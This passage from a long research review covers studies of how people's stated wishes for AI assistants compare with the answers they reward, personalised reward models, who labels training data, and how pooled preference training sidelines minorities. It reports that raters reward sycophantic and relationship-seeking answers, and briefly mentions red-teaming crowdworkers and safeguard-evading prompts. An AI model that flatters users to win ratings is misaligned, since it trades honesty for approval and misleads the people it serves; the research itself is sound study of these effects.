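| Informational density | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Refusal language | Phrases such as "as an AI" or "I cannot provide" | −2.14 |

Length had the largest weight, although nobody had rated its importance in the survey. In conversations about controversies, its weight was 1.68 points higher than in unguided ones, and the penalty for refusal language was 1.18 points smaller. People therefore seem to tolerate refusals better on controversial subjects.

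Together, the 12 features explain only a modest part of what people liked. The model's identity and the answer's position accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding the features raised this to 25.6%.

Later turns are a useful check because both answers came from the same model. Length was still worth 1.84 points, but when Chen and colleagues used the weights from the opening turn to predict which of two later answers a person preferred, they were right only 54.8% of the time.

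More recent evidence suggests that the taste for length is not peculiar to PRISM, whose models date from 2023 and had instructions to be brief. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed about 115,000 English-language votes from 2024 and 2025 on the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Answers there averaged 800 tokens (words or parts of words), whereas the median opening answer in PRISM had 57 words. Another AI model scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. When two answers were equally accurate and otherwise alike, one that was a standard deviation longer won 60% of the time.

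Accuracy had the largest effect on votes. Answers that scored 7 for accuracy won 73% of the time against answers that scored 3, but answers with a perfect score won only 57% of the time against answers that scored 7. When an answer was already fairly accurate, an extra standard deviation of length helped it slightly more than perfect accuracy did.

### Three ways to measure the same quality

Chen and colleagues mainly asked whether people who gave a quality high priority also rewarded it more. They converted each person's seven survey scores into relative priorities by subtracting the person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. This separates someone who cares especially about creativity from someone who gives everything a high score.

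They then tested whether the weight on a feature rose with the person's priority for the matching quality. On average, it rose by 0.09 points for each standard deviation of priority, with a standard error of 0.08, so the increase is too small to matter and may be zero. For relevance, an increase of that size would raise the value of one standard deviation of the feature from 3.69 points to 3.78 for people whose priority for helpfulness was one standard deviation higher.

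One could conclude that people don't know what they want. But the result depends on whether the text features capture what people mean by these qualities, so Chen and colleagues measured each quality in two further ways. Here is what the three measures involve for "factual and informative":

| Measure | What it records for "factual and informative" | Average match with priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Single text feature | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 to 0.08 |
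| Combination of text features | All 12 features, weighted by how well each predicts that people will call an answer factual | 0.33 to 0.42 |
| Other people's opinion of the model | How factual other participants found the answers they chose from that model | 0.85 to 0.93 |

The lower figure in each range comes from analyzing all three measures together, and the higher one from analyzing that measure alone. To keep a person's own opinions out of the second and third measures, Chen and colleagues built them from a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half.

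The third measure supports the opposite conclusion, that people who gave a quality high priority favoured models that others considered strong on it. The difference between the first and third measures is well beyond chance. The result for the combination of features falls between them and can't be clearly distinguished from either.

The single text features were poor measures of what people perceived. Numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to how factual people found an answer, and cautious phrases had no relation to how safe they found it. People did find longer answers more factual, so a person who wants facts may reward length, ignore the density of numbers, and still get what they asked for. Arena's voters strongly rewarded accuracy when an AI model rated it directly, which also suggests that the text features are part of the problem.

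Poor measurement may not be the whole explanation. The features for good writing and for covering several viewpoints corresponded to people's perceptions, if only modestly, but people who prioritized those qualities didn't clearly reward the features more. The estimates for individual qualities are too imprecise to settle this.

The match on the third measure could have reflected general quality, because models that people considered strong on one quality were usually strong on all seven (the average correlation was 0.92). To test this, Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the wrong quality, for example creativity with safety, and the average match fell from 0.93 to −0.06. With the original pairs, the match was still clear, at 0.29, after they removed what the seven qualities had in common.

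Even so, the match is modest. The gain was 0.9 points, while the best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart. The third measure also gives every answer from a model the same score, so it shows that people's priorities fit the models they favour, but not that those priorities fit their choices between two answers from the same model.

The match was strongest for helpfulness (1.50) and good writing (1.43) and weakest for values (0.17, standard error 0.29), as one would expect if people's values differ. If other participants think a model writes well, you probably will too, but a model that they say reflects their values may not reflect yours.

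### Requests for shorter or longer answers

Specific requests were a better guide to what people rewarded. After each conversation, participants commented on what they would change, and Chen and colleagues wrote rules to detect requests about length. They found that 7% of participants asked at least once for a shorter answer, and 24% asked at least once for a longer or more detailed one. PRISM's answers were short, so participants' general tendency to rate longer answers higher agrees with what most of those who mentioned length said they wanted.

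People who asked for shorter answers rewarded length less. The estimated weight on length was about 3 points lower for someone who had asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations than for someone who had not asked in any. The person who had asked would still, on average, rate longer answers somewhat higher. The link also held when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations, so people were not simply describing a rating they had just given.

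The requests people made in a conversation showed no clear link to the answers they rewarded in it. This may be because they were commenting on an answer they had already rated highest. For example, someone could rate a long answer highest and then write that it was "too long".

The rules missed about four in five requests, especially indirect ones such as asking for more examples, and about a quarter of those they flagged were false alarms, so the real link could be stronger or weaker than the estimate.

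How people prioritized the seven survey qualities relative to one another had no clear relationship with how much they rewarded length. The one surprise in the unadjusted survey scores was that people who thought it more important for an AI to reflect their values rewarded length less.

Some people seem to prefer shorter answers consistently. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight people put on length has a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17, both relative to the spread of each person's ratings. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people favour shorter answers. Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 9% of Arena users favour shorter answers, and that 46% dislike emoji. They couldn't follow individual users, so some of the variation may come from the same people wanting different things on different days.

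### Wishes that last and answers that flatter

People's general wishes seem fairly stable, so a change of mind between stating a wish and rating an answer probably doesn't explain the weak correlations within PRISM, where the survey and the conversations were part of one study. In the PRISM-X study, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants in September 2025 and showed them the instructions they had written for an ideal assistant nearly two years earlier. They found that 92% agreed the instructions still represented what they wanted. People may be inclined to endorse their own words, and 47% made edits when invited to, but most of the edits were small.

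The returning participants then talked with four models without knowing which was which. GPT-5.4 scored the models' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. For answers of equal length, each additional point had the following association with a participant's rating on a 100-point scale:

- specific, tailored content: +4.9 points;
- sycophancy: +2.3 points;
- relationship-seeking, such as claiming shared experiences: +1.1 points;
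- taking clear positions: no detectable effect.

Rewarding specific content fits with wanting helpful answers, but few people ask for flattery. In PRISM's opening survey, some participants asked for an AI that "Challenges my biased views". People may reward sycophancy without recognising it because an answer that agrees with them can look correct. Similarly, participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw validating chatbots as unbiased.

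The result for relationship-seeking is harder to interpret because it averages PRISM participants who had asked for a warm, human-like assistant with others who had asked for a distant one. If the first group rated relationship-seeking answers higher and the second group was indifferent, the average would be positive even though nobody had rewarded something they opposed. Only a separate estimate for the people who had asked for distance could show whether they did.

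PRISM-X also shows that what people "reward" depends on how researchers measure it. The model that participants rated highest was also the one they said they would pay the most for 72% of the time, and the one they put first when ranking the same four conversations 69% of the time. These direct judgements matched behaviour, such as which model a person wrote to first or how much they wrote, only 30% to 39% of the time. With four models, chance would produce 25%. Because these measures often disagree, no survey answer could predict all of them well.

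### Qualities people mention only in advance

People also write about different things before and after they see answers. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) compared PRISM participants' instructions for an ideal assistant with HelpSteer2 raters' reasons for preferring one answer to another. For each theme, it counted the texts that contained at least one keyword, such as "polite", "friendly" or "rude" for tone.

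| Theme | Reasons for choices in HelpSteer2 | Wishes in PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Direct | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |

Bell and colleagues attribute the gaps to how the models already behave. If both answers are polite and neither is prejudiced, a rater can't choose between them on manners or fairness. Raters can still choose based on tone when it differs. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user wrote, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers asked what this meant, and the rater preferred one because the other seemed "a little snarky".

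The comparison is flawed because different people wrote the two sets of texts in response to different questions. One HelpSteer2 rater listed reasons under the headings "Helpfulness" and "Clarity", which suggests that some raters were working through a list of criteria. Counting keywords is also crude. For example, "what kind of answer" would count as a comment on tone because "kind" is one of the tone keywords.

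PRISM allows a rough check because the same participants wrote instructions and commented on their conversations. In the word counts Kirk and colleagues published, "friendly" appears 99 times in the 1,500 sets of instructions, or 6.6 times per hundred sets. It isn't among the 20 most common adjectives in the comments on about 8,000 conversations, so it appears at most 1.6 times per hundred comments. "Helpful" appears about five times per hundred in both. The comments were about a quarter shorter than the instructions, which is too little to explain the drop in "friendly."

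A difference between the two sets of people therefore doesn't fully explain the drop in mentions of friendliness. But mentions of "factual" also fell, from about 15 per hundred instructions to 4 per hundred comments, even though people gave factuality an average score of 79 when asked directly to rate it as a reason for their choices.

Methods that infer principles from choices alone have difficulty detecting qualities that rarely decide a choice. Bell and colleagues used one such method, inverse constitutional AI, to extract ten principles from HelpSteer2, and all ten were about things like clarity, detail and structure. Their second list, drawn half from raters' written reasons and half from PRISM participants' wishes, included impartiality and avoiding harm. Of 51 Americans who compared the two lists, 41 preferred the second for their own use. But when another 50 people judged principles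 from both lists one at a time, they agreed with them about equally. People seem to have minded when a whole list left out ethics, but not to have valued individual ethical principles more than individual principles about style.

### Whether the gap differs between groups

There is very little evidence on whether people's ratings match their stated wishes better in some groups than in others. Chen and colleagues give separate estimates only for PRISM's American and British samples and for people with different levels of AI experience. They report none by age or gender, or for any other country.

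The average match between priorities and single text features was 0.07 in the United States and 0.08 in the United Kingdom, close to the 0.09 for everyone. This is weak evidence that the two countries are alike, because the standard errors were 0.22 and 0.19, and a difference would have had to be almost 0.6 to be statistically significant. These estimates also use the measure that showed no match in PRISM as a whole. Chen and colleagues don't give national figures for the measure that did show a match, which is based on other people's opinions of the models.

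The match between what people said they wanted and what they rewarded was also not detectably closer for those who used language models at least weekly than for those who used them less. This comparison, too, relied on single text features.

In one earlier analysis of PRISM, men asked for friendliness and support in their written instructions less often than other participants did. In another, Kyrychenko and colleagues found no significant difference in how much men and other participants rewarded compassion or respect. Women may therefore ask for friendliness more often without rewarding it more. The evidence is weak, because software that scores compassion may miss what people mean by "friendliness", just as counting numbers and capitalised words missed what they meant by "factual".

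PRISM has enough men, women, Americans and Britons for researchers to repeat the comparison separately for each group using other participants' opinions of the models. Its samples of Muslims, Hindus and people born in Asia are too small for that.

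## How well background predicts an individual's choices

A difference between two groups can be real but useless for predicting what any one person will choose. Suppose researchers show a warm answer and a cooler one to 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 62% of the first group and 54% of the second prefer the warm one. If the groups had the same tastes, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 3,500 such studies. Yet someone guessing each person's choice should guess "warm" every time, whether or not they know the person's group, because most people in both groups prefer the warm answer. They will be right 58% of the time either way.

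Knowing which group a person belongs to improves guesses about their preference only if the majorities of the groups prefer different answers. For example, if 62% of one group and 46% of another group of the same size preferred a warm answer to a cool one, guessing "warm" for everyone would be right 54% of the time. Guessing "warm" for the first group and "cool" for the second would be right 58% of the time.

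The original gap could still matter to a company, which could expect 80 more people per thousand to prefer the warm answer in the first group than in the second. Several characteristics that don't help predict choices individually might also do so together. Researchers therefore test prediction directly by fitting a model to some of the ratings, giving it information about each rater, and checking whether this information improves its predictions of other ratings.

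### A prediction contest on PRISM

Chen and colleagues ran such a comparison with 1,309 PRISM participants. They started with a pooled model, which treats everyone alike. It used each answer's text features, its position on the screen and the AI model that wrote it to predict which of two opening answers a participant had scored higher. It was right for 65.8% of pairs. The table shows how much various additions changed that figure.

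| Addition to the pooled model | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Requests and praise in the person's comments on other conversations | +0.13 |
| Which models the person rated highly in other conversations | +0.13 |
| The person's written wishes for an ideal assistant | +0.06 |
| Weights on text features learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| The person's reasons for other choices | −0.17 |
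| Survey priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| No personal information, but a better pooled model | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points means one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs. This gain may be due to chance, because Chen and colleagues made 12 comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. The better pooled model made one more correct prediction in 90 pairs. About a third of its gain came from training on pairwise choices instead of scores, and the rest came from a more flexible method that can learn, for example, that extra length stops helping beyond a certain point.

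Including demographics made the predictions clearly worse. This can happen because a model fitted to a limited number of people also learns coincidences. If the few older Chileans in the training data happened to like lists, the model would wrongly predict that other older Chileans like them too.

Weights learned from a person's other ratings slightly reduced the error in predicted scores but did not detectably change the order of the answers. As with the warm and cool answers, knowing more about someone can improve an estimate of how much they will like an answer without changing which answer they are likely to prefer.

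### Stable tastes that a few conversations can't reveal

The contest doesn't show that everyone has the same tastes. Chen and colleagues also split the variation in how much people rewarded each feature into a part that was stable for each person and a part that changed from one conversation to the next. The stable part was statistically clear for five of the 12 features and was largest for length, followed by refusal language. For most features, though, the part that changed between conversations was at least as large.

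Measuring one person's taste is much harder than showing that tastes differ. When Chen and colleagues estimated the weights separately from two random halves of each person's conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. A correlation this low is consistent with stable tastes. When the researchers simulated participants with stable differences of the size they had estimated, the correlations were just as low, at 0.01 to 0.04.

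Each half contained only about three conversations, with around 11 rated answers. Each half would need about 60 conversations to raise the correlation for length to 0.5, according to a rough estimate from a standard formula for how reliability grows with the amount of data.

### Separating shared preferences from personal ones

Community Alignment has far more choices per person, so it offers a better chance of finding personal tastes. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for them there and in PRISM. They began with an existing reward model that turns each prompt and answer into a list of 4,096 numbers. Their method then learns how much each number should count:

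reward for this person = the answer's numbers × (shared weights + this person's adjustments)

Suppose one of the numbers measured warmth and had a shared weight of 2. An adjustment of +1 would describe someone who likes warmth more than most people. An adjustment of −3 would give a total of −1 and describe someone who prefers cooler answers. The real numbers seldom have such a simple meaning. The method builds each person's 4,096 adjustments from a few patterns that all raters share, rather than learning each one separately, so people differ only in how much of each pattern they have.

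Eldagla and colleagues tested a method that combines weights shared by all raters with adjustments for each person. They used 200 Community Alignment raters, who had a median of 225 usable English pairs each. The method predicted about 67% of new choices, compared with 64% for the original reward model. Setting the personal adjustments to zero, which leaves only what raters have in common, changed the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so nearly all of the gain came from the shared weights.

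The adjustments didn't help even for the 141 raters with at least 200 pairs, and they could make predictions worse for people who weren't in the training data. The shared weights alone predicted 66.6% of these people's choices. Accuracy fell to 65.4% when the researchers fitted adjustments to five choices from each person, and was still below the baseline, at 66.1%, with 50 choices. In PRISM, which has far fewer pairs per person, a participant's own weights predicted their choices no better than another randomly chosen participant's weights did.

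A method that can't detect personal tastes would give the same results, so Eldagla and colleagues tested whether theirs could detect tastes they had planted. They altered the numbers for PRISM's answers so that two groups of people had opposite preferences along one direction. Accuracy was 54% without the planted preference and 83% with it, using only 15 pairs per person. In a second check, with 60 artificial raters who often had opposite preferences, each rater's own weights predicted 91% of choices, while a single set of weights for everyone predicted 52%.

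These checks show that the method can find strong, opposed preferences. Real tastes may be harder to find, because people often differ in how much they like something rather than whether they like it. Nine in ten PRISM participants probably favour longer answers to some degree, so a shared weight on length already predicts the right direction for most of them. The planted preferences were also, by design, expressible with the 4,096 numbers. If those numbers leave out something a person cares about, changing their weights can't capture it.

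LoRe, an earlier method for personal reward models, had appeared to do much better. Eldagla and colleagues found that its published code left brackets and quotation marks around the rejected answers but not around the chosen ones, so a model could recognise a rejected answer by its punctuation. When they corrected the error, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%. In correspondence, LoRe's developers attributed their higher published figures to this error.

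### PRISM-X: asking the same people again

Predicting old ratings is only an indirect test of whether people would prefer an assistant adapted to them. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues tested this directly with the 530 returning participants. The four models in their blind comparison were:

- a small Llama model as Meta released it;
- the same model after further training on everyone's PRISM ratings;
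- a model trained on the same ratings that also learned a short code for each participant, which it received before every prompt;
- a Llama model that received a written description of the participant.

Participants held four sets of conversations, three on PRISM's original themes and one about their emotional wellbeing. In each set, they sent an opening prompt to all four models, picked the best answer, and then continued talking with all four side by side.

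| Model | Share of first choices | Later rating, compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ratings plus personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original Llama | 22.0% | – |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on everyone's ratings accounts for most of the improvement. The personal code added about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, a small but statistically detectable gain. Participants ranked the model with the code above the pooled model 51% of the time and were willing to pay ten cents a week more for it.

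Kirk and colleagues suggest that people's preferences overlap more than one might expect. They also point out that a prompt reveals something about the person who wrote it. If people who ask about scripture tend to like one kind of answer and people who ask about statistics another, a pooled model can learn to answer each prompt accordingly without knowing who sent it, so a personal code would add little.

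Another possible explanation is that participants' preferences had changed since 2023, when the ratings behind the codes were made. The share of participants using AI language models daily rose from 5% to 32%, but what they said they wanted hardly changed. Kirk and colleagues sorted the wishes in participants' original and edited instructions into 20 themes. Only personalised guidance became significantly more common, with the share asking for it rising from 42% to 50%. Participants' taste in actual answers could still have shifted, since stated wishes are a poor guide to ratings.

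The model with a written description did worse than the original, but it also gave the shortest opening answers, averaging 262 characters compared with 306 for the original and about 355 for the two trained models. After the researchers adjusted for length, its disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant, so the result doesn't show that descriptions are uninformative.

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned two kinds of description. One gave only demographic details such as age, gender and employment. The other added a GPT-4o summary of the person's wishes, conversations and ratings. Models given only demographic details were rated 0.9 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 points lower to 1.9 points higher. A footnote gives raw averages of 52 for demographics and 59 for the summaries, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. In the regression behind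 the estimate, ratings of the two sizes of Llama model that received the descriptions also differ by about 7 points, so the raw averages may partly reflect model size.

The study also tested whether an AI model could stand in for the participants. GPT-4o received each person's demographics, written wishes and self-description, then ranked the four conversations that person had held. It identified the person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 69% for the participant's own ratings. The profile may have contributed little to this result, since one can see which conversation went better without knowing someone's age or values. When GPT-4o had to hold the conversations itself, it was right 32% of the time, compared with about 31% for always naming the model with the personal code.

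### Predicting ratings from demographics

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how well demographics predict people's judgements of a text, rather than their choices between answers. They combined five datasets in which people of known background rated how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. The safety ratings came from DICES, and the other four datasets contained tweets, Reddit comments and emails. The researchers trained a Llama model to predict individual ratings from the text alone, from the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text and an arbitrary number identifying the rater.

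Demographics somewhat improved the model's predictions of how people in its training data would rate new texts. A number identifying each person helped far more, and adding demographics to that number made no substantial difference. For people not in the training data, predictions that used demographics were no better than predictions from the text alone.

The two results fit together because a list of characteristics can identify a person. If only one rater in the data is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, the model can learn her habits from that description, just as it can from an ID number. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics mainly improved predictions for raters with unique combinations of characteristics. When a model is tested on the same raters it was trained on, researchers can therefore mistake what it learned about individuals for what it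 learned about groups.

Other researchers skip the training and tell a model to answer as a member of a group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 openly available models and three of the same five tasks. They tested predictions about groups by comparing the probabilities a model gave to each point on a five-point scale with the spread of the group's ratings. This comparison can distinguish a unanimous group from a sharply divided one even when their average ratings are the same.

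The score is 1 if the model's probabilities exactly match the distribution of the group's ratings, and 0 if all the model's probability is at one end of the scale and all the group's ratings are at the other. Between these extremes, the score is lower the more probability would have to move, and the farther it would have to move, to make the two match.

Without a profile, the models matched white raters and people with college degrees best. For models trained to follow instructions, the kind people use as assistants, adding a profile made little difference on average. But it brought them closer to white raters, men, and people with high-school or college education, and moved them further from Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees. Profiles did the most harm when the models rated offensiveness. Telling a model to answer as a Black person lowered its match with Black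 raters by 0.074, equivalent to moving 30% of the probability one step further from their ratings. For Black women, the drop was 0.087.

The next table shows why, using average offensiveness ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. With an accurate profile, the two columns would match.

| Group | How the group differed from all raters | How the profile changed the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
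| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The women in the data found the comments about as offensive as everyone else did, but the models gave higher offensiveness ratings when given a woman's profile. For Black raters, the models exaggerated a real difference. The more a profile raised the models' ratings, the less closely they matched those of the people it described. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profiles evoke stereotypes. A developer using such a model to estimate what Black women consider offensive would get better estimates by leaving the profile out.

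In models that had not yet gone through instruction training, a profile improved the match with every group. This suggests that the harm seen in instruction-trained models comes from the later training.

### Why wide differences may not show up in predictions

Differences in values sometimes reverse which answer people prefer. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, conservatives and liberals each gave much higher approval to the answer that argued their own side of a political issue. Knowing someone's position on the issue would have helped predict which of the two answers they preferred. But the answers were deliberately one-sided, and a person's position on the issue is far more specific information than their age or gender.

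PRISM's models mostly gave similar answers on contested subjects, and participants rated too few answers to reveal a stable taste. These limits apply less to Community Alignment, where many raters made over 200 choices between deliberately varied answers. Its prompts may be a bigger limit, since the ones the researchers supplied avoided politics.

The tests may also miss what people care about. For example, Chen and colleagues' text features don't record whether an answer supports the participant's opinion on abortion. Eldagla and colleagues used numbers from a reward model trained on other people's preferences, and that model may have retained little information about how individuals differ.

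*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) supports the idea that the choice of answers matters. It tests reward models on pairs of answers, using criteria based on an individual user's stated needs. Without the user's profile, the models picked the right answer 70–75% of the time, partly because almost everyone shares some of these criteria, such as a clear structure. The paper attributes the remaining gap of more than 20 points to personal preference, but some of it could be ordinary error, since reward models also misjudge qualities that everyone wants. Because the criteria come from stated needs, the benchmark can't show how often such differences decide what people choose in practice.

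An individual's ratings are easier to predict than their choices. In the PluriHarms study, a model predicted a person's harm scores better when given some of their other scores, and Orlikowski and colleagues' model improved greatly when given each rater's identifying number. Part of that success probably comes from learning how strict each person is, which doesn't help predict which of two answers they will choose.

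Adjustments for groups might work even though personal adjustments failed. One woman's tastes are hard to estimate from fifteen choices, but thousands of choices by hundreds of women could give a precise estimate of how women's tastes differ from men's on average. Of the tests of demographics covered here, only Chen and colleagues' directly concerns choices between an assistant's answers, and PRISM didn't record political affiliation. Community Alignment records it, but Eldagla and colleagues fitted adjustments only for individuals.

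## Who labels the training data and what pooling does to minority preferences

A developer that can't tailor an assistant to each user has to train one for everyone, so it matters whose labels it collects and how it combines them. AI companies' best-documented preference data are from 2020 to 2023. The models trained on those data are obsolete, but companies have since published much less about their raters.

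### Raters whose backgrounds are known

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on rankings by about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a voluntary survey that 19 of them answered. Nearly nine in ten respondents had a university degree. The largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each (about four people), and Americans, at 17%.

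Anthropic's early raters all lived in the United States. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes 28 "select" workers, who received advanced instructions, and 115 others. The 28 included one Black person, one Hispanic person and nobody aged 55 or over. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that all the raters for a DeepMind chatbot lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language.

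| Raters | Women | Under 35 | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (19 replies) | 44% | 74% | 32% |
| Anthropic, select workers (28) | 46% | 46% | 68% |
| Anthropic, other workers (115) | 52% | 25% | 82% |
| DeepMind | 54% | 48% | 81% |

The volunteers who built OpenAssistant, a public dataset, were a more lopsided group. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports that 89% of 270 survey respondents were men and that the median age was 26. The survey was announced on the project's chat server, and those who answered may not represent everyone who took part in the project.

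The raters therefore differed a great deal between projects. InstructGPT's raters were most often young Asian graduates, while Anthropic's were most often white Americans. Raters for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, were more likely than InstructGPT's to be white and American, though 30% were Filipino. The surveys in the table didn't cover religion or politics, so they don't show how many of these raters were devout or conservative.

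Demographic figures for annotators count people rather than labels. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes about 300 American crowdworkers who tried to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful answers. Around 50 of them produced about 80% of the attacks, or about 20 times as many per person as the rest. Two thirds of the workers had a degree, compared with a third of Americans, but the share of attacks written by graduates could be higher or lower than two thirds. A few heavy contributors also supplied a large part of the OpenAssistant dataset.

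How a company selects and instructs raters may matter as much as their nationality. OpenAI preferred applicants who agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a loose cut-off of 75%. A Filipino rater who passed this test probably shared more of the researchers' opinions than a randomly chosen Filipino would. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so it also asked applicants which cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. Anthropic didn't select for agreement and mostly let its raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which left more room for their own values.

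### What developers have disclosed since

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documents for six model families, up to GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4. Most of its information about raters comes from the early papers. OpenAI published nothing further on raters' selection or background after InstructGPT. Anthropic wrote that it used several data-work platforms, which are responsible for engaging and managing the workers. Google mentioned considering gender, age and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not make clear whether these included preference data. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but gave neither the number of raters nor their demographics. Alibaba disclosed nothing about the raters for its Qwen models.

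For these models, the public doesn't know how many people rated answers, where they lived, how old they were or how the work was divided among them. Chalkidis last updated his audit in September 2025, and newer models have since replaced those it covers. In 2025, Meta published the backgrounds of the raters in Community Alignment, and OpenAI described the 1,000 people in its collective alignment exercise. Both were research projects and don't show who rates answers for the companies' commercial assistants.

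The old datasets may also have influenced later models. Meta added Anthropic's public data, about 160,000 comparisons, to its own when it trained the reward models for Llama 2. Meta wrote that most of its training data for Llama 3 was model-generated. The question of whose preferences count remains when an AI judge replaces human raters, because the judge may itself have been trained on human ratings.

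### What pooling does to a minority

Suppose that raters compare two answers, X and Y. A majority group, 80% of the raters, chooses X 70% of the time. The other 20% choose X only 20% of the time. If everyone judges the same number of pairs, the share of choices that favour X is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained on these choices scores X higher than Y by ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41.

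Reinforcement learning then turns this modest lead into something close to unanimity. If training ran to its theoretical optimum, the assistant's odds of giving X would be

odds after training = odds before training × e^(0.41/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the assistant close to its earlier version. OpenAI set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT. With that value, an assistant that started with even odds would end up favouring X by more than 600 million to one. Real training stops well before this point, but it moves in the same direction. Members of the minority get X as reliably as everyone else, although they would choose Y 80% of the time.

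If the developer gives the two groups equal weight, the share for X falls to (0.7 + 0.2)/2 = 0.45. The reward gap becomes −0.20, and the assistant gives everyone Y. Without such weights, the minority would need to supply more than 40% of the labels for the assistant to choose Y.

A developer who checks only overall results may miss a model's errors about particular groups. Wu and Bodhwani give an example of two equal-sized groups, one of which chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is off by 60 percentage points for each, but its overall prediction of 50% is correct.

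There is some evidence that pooled reward models fit certain groups poorly. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of raters and tested each version on the raters it hadn't seen. In the Community Alignment dataset, the models were much worse at predicting the choices of unseen raters with no education beyond secondary school. These raters didn't differ from the others in their command of English or in the subjects they discussed. But nearly all of them came from a second round of recruitment that Meta ran to find less educated people. Something else about that round could explain the models' worse predictions, so the result doesn't show that education itself shapes what people prefer.

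### Pooled training as a vote

With only two answers, pooled training favours whichever gets more than half the choices. With more answers, it can overturn a majority preference. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled training ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

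Take five raters and three answers. Three raters rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to the other two answers | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (to B), 60% (to C) | 0.60 |
| B | 40% (to A), 100% (to C) | 0.70 |
| C | 40% (to A), 0% (to B) | 0.20 |

B wins, although most raters prefer A to everything else. That may be a good outcome, because B is everyone's first or second choice and A is the last choice of two raters. Pooling can therefore help a minority when an acceptable compromise is among the answers. But if the developer had left out C, A would have won, so the choice of candidate answers affects whose preferences prevail.

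The rule also rewards strategic voting. If A's three supporters falsely rank B last, B's count drops to 0.40 and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who want to influence a model have this incentive.

A minority with strong preferences is at a disadvantage because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the advice for most users but badly harms those who need it.

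Suppose that 80% of the students lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 20 points. Mentioning it produces an average gain of 3.2 points, but 80% of comparisons go against it. If the low-income students gained only 1 point, mentioning the grant would produce an average loss of 0.6 points, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

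Ratings could in principle show how strongly people feel. A model trained to predict numerical scores learns each answer's average score, so a 20-point gain counts 20 times as much as a 1-point gain. But someone who tends to use the ends of the slider would then have more influence than someone who stays near the middle. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Relying on comparisons instead matters less when people disagree to a similar degree about every answer, because comparisons and average scores then generally rank the answers the same way.

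"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proposes a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range suggests that raters judged the answer by different standards, even if nobody recorded who they were. The researchers tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of choices scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. When the researchers judged answers by the low end of their predicted range, the figure was 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

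The disagreement in that test came from different instructions rather than different backgrounds. Judging an answer by the low end of its range of scores could protect a minority that strongly objects to it, but would also count against any answer that divides people, including one that a minority badly wants.

### Letting one group choose for everyone

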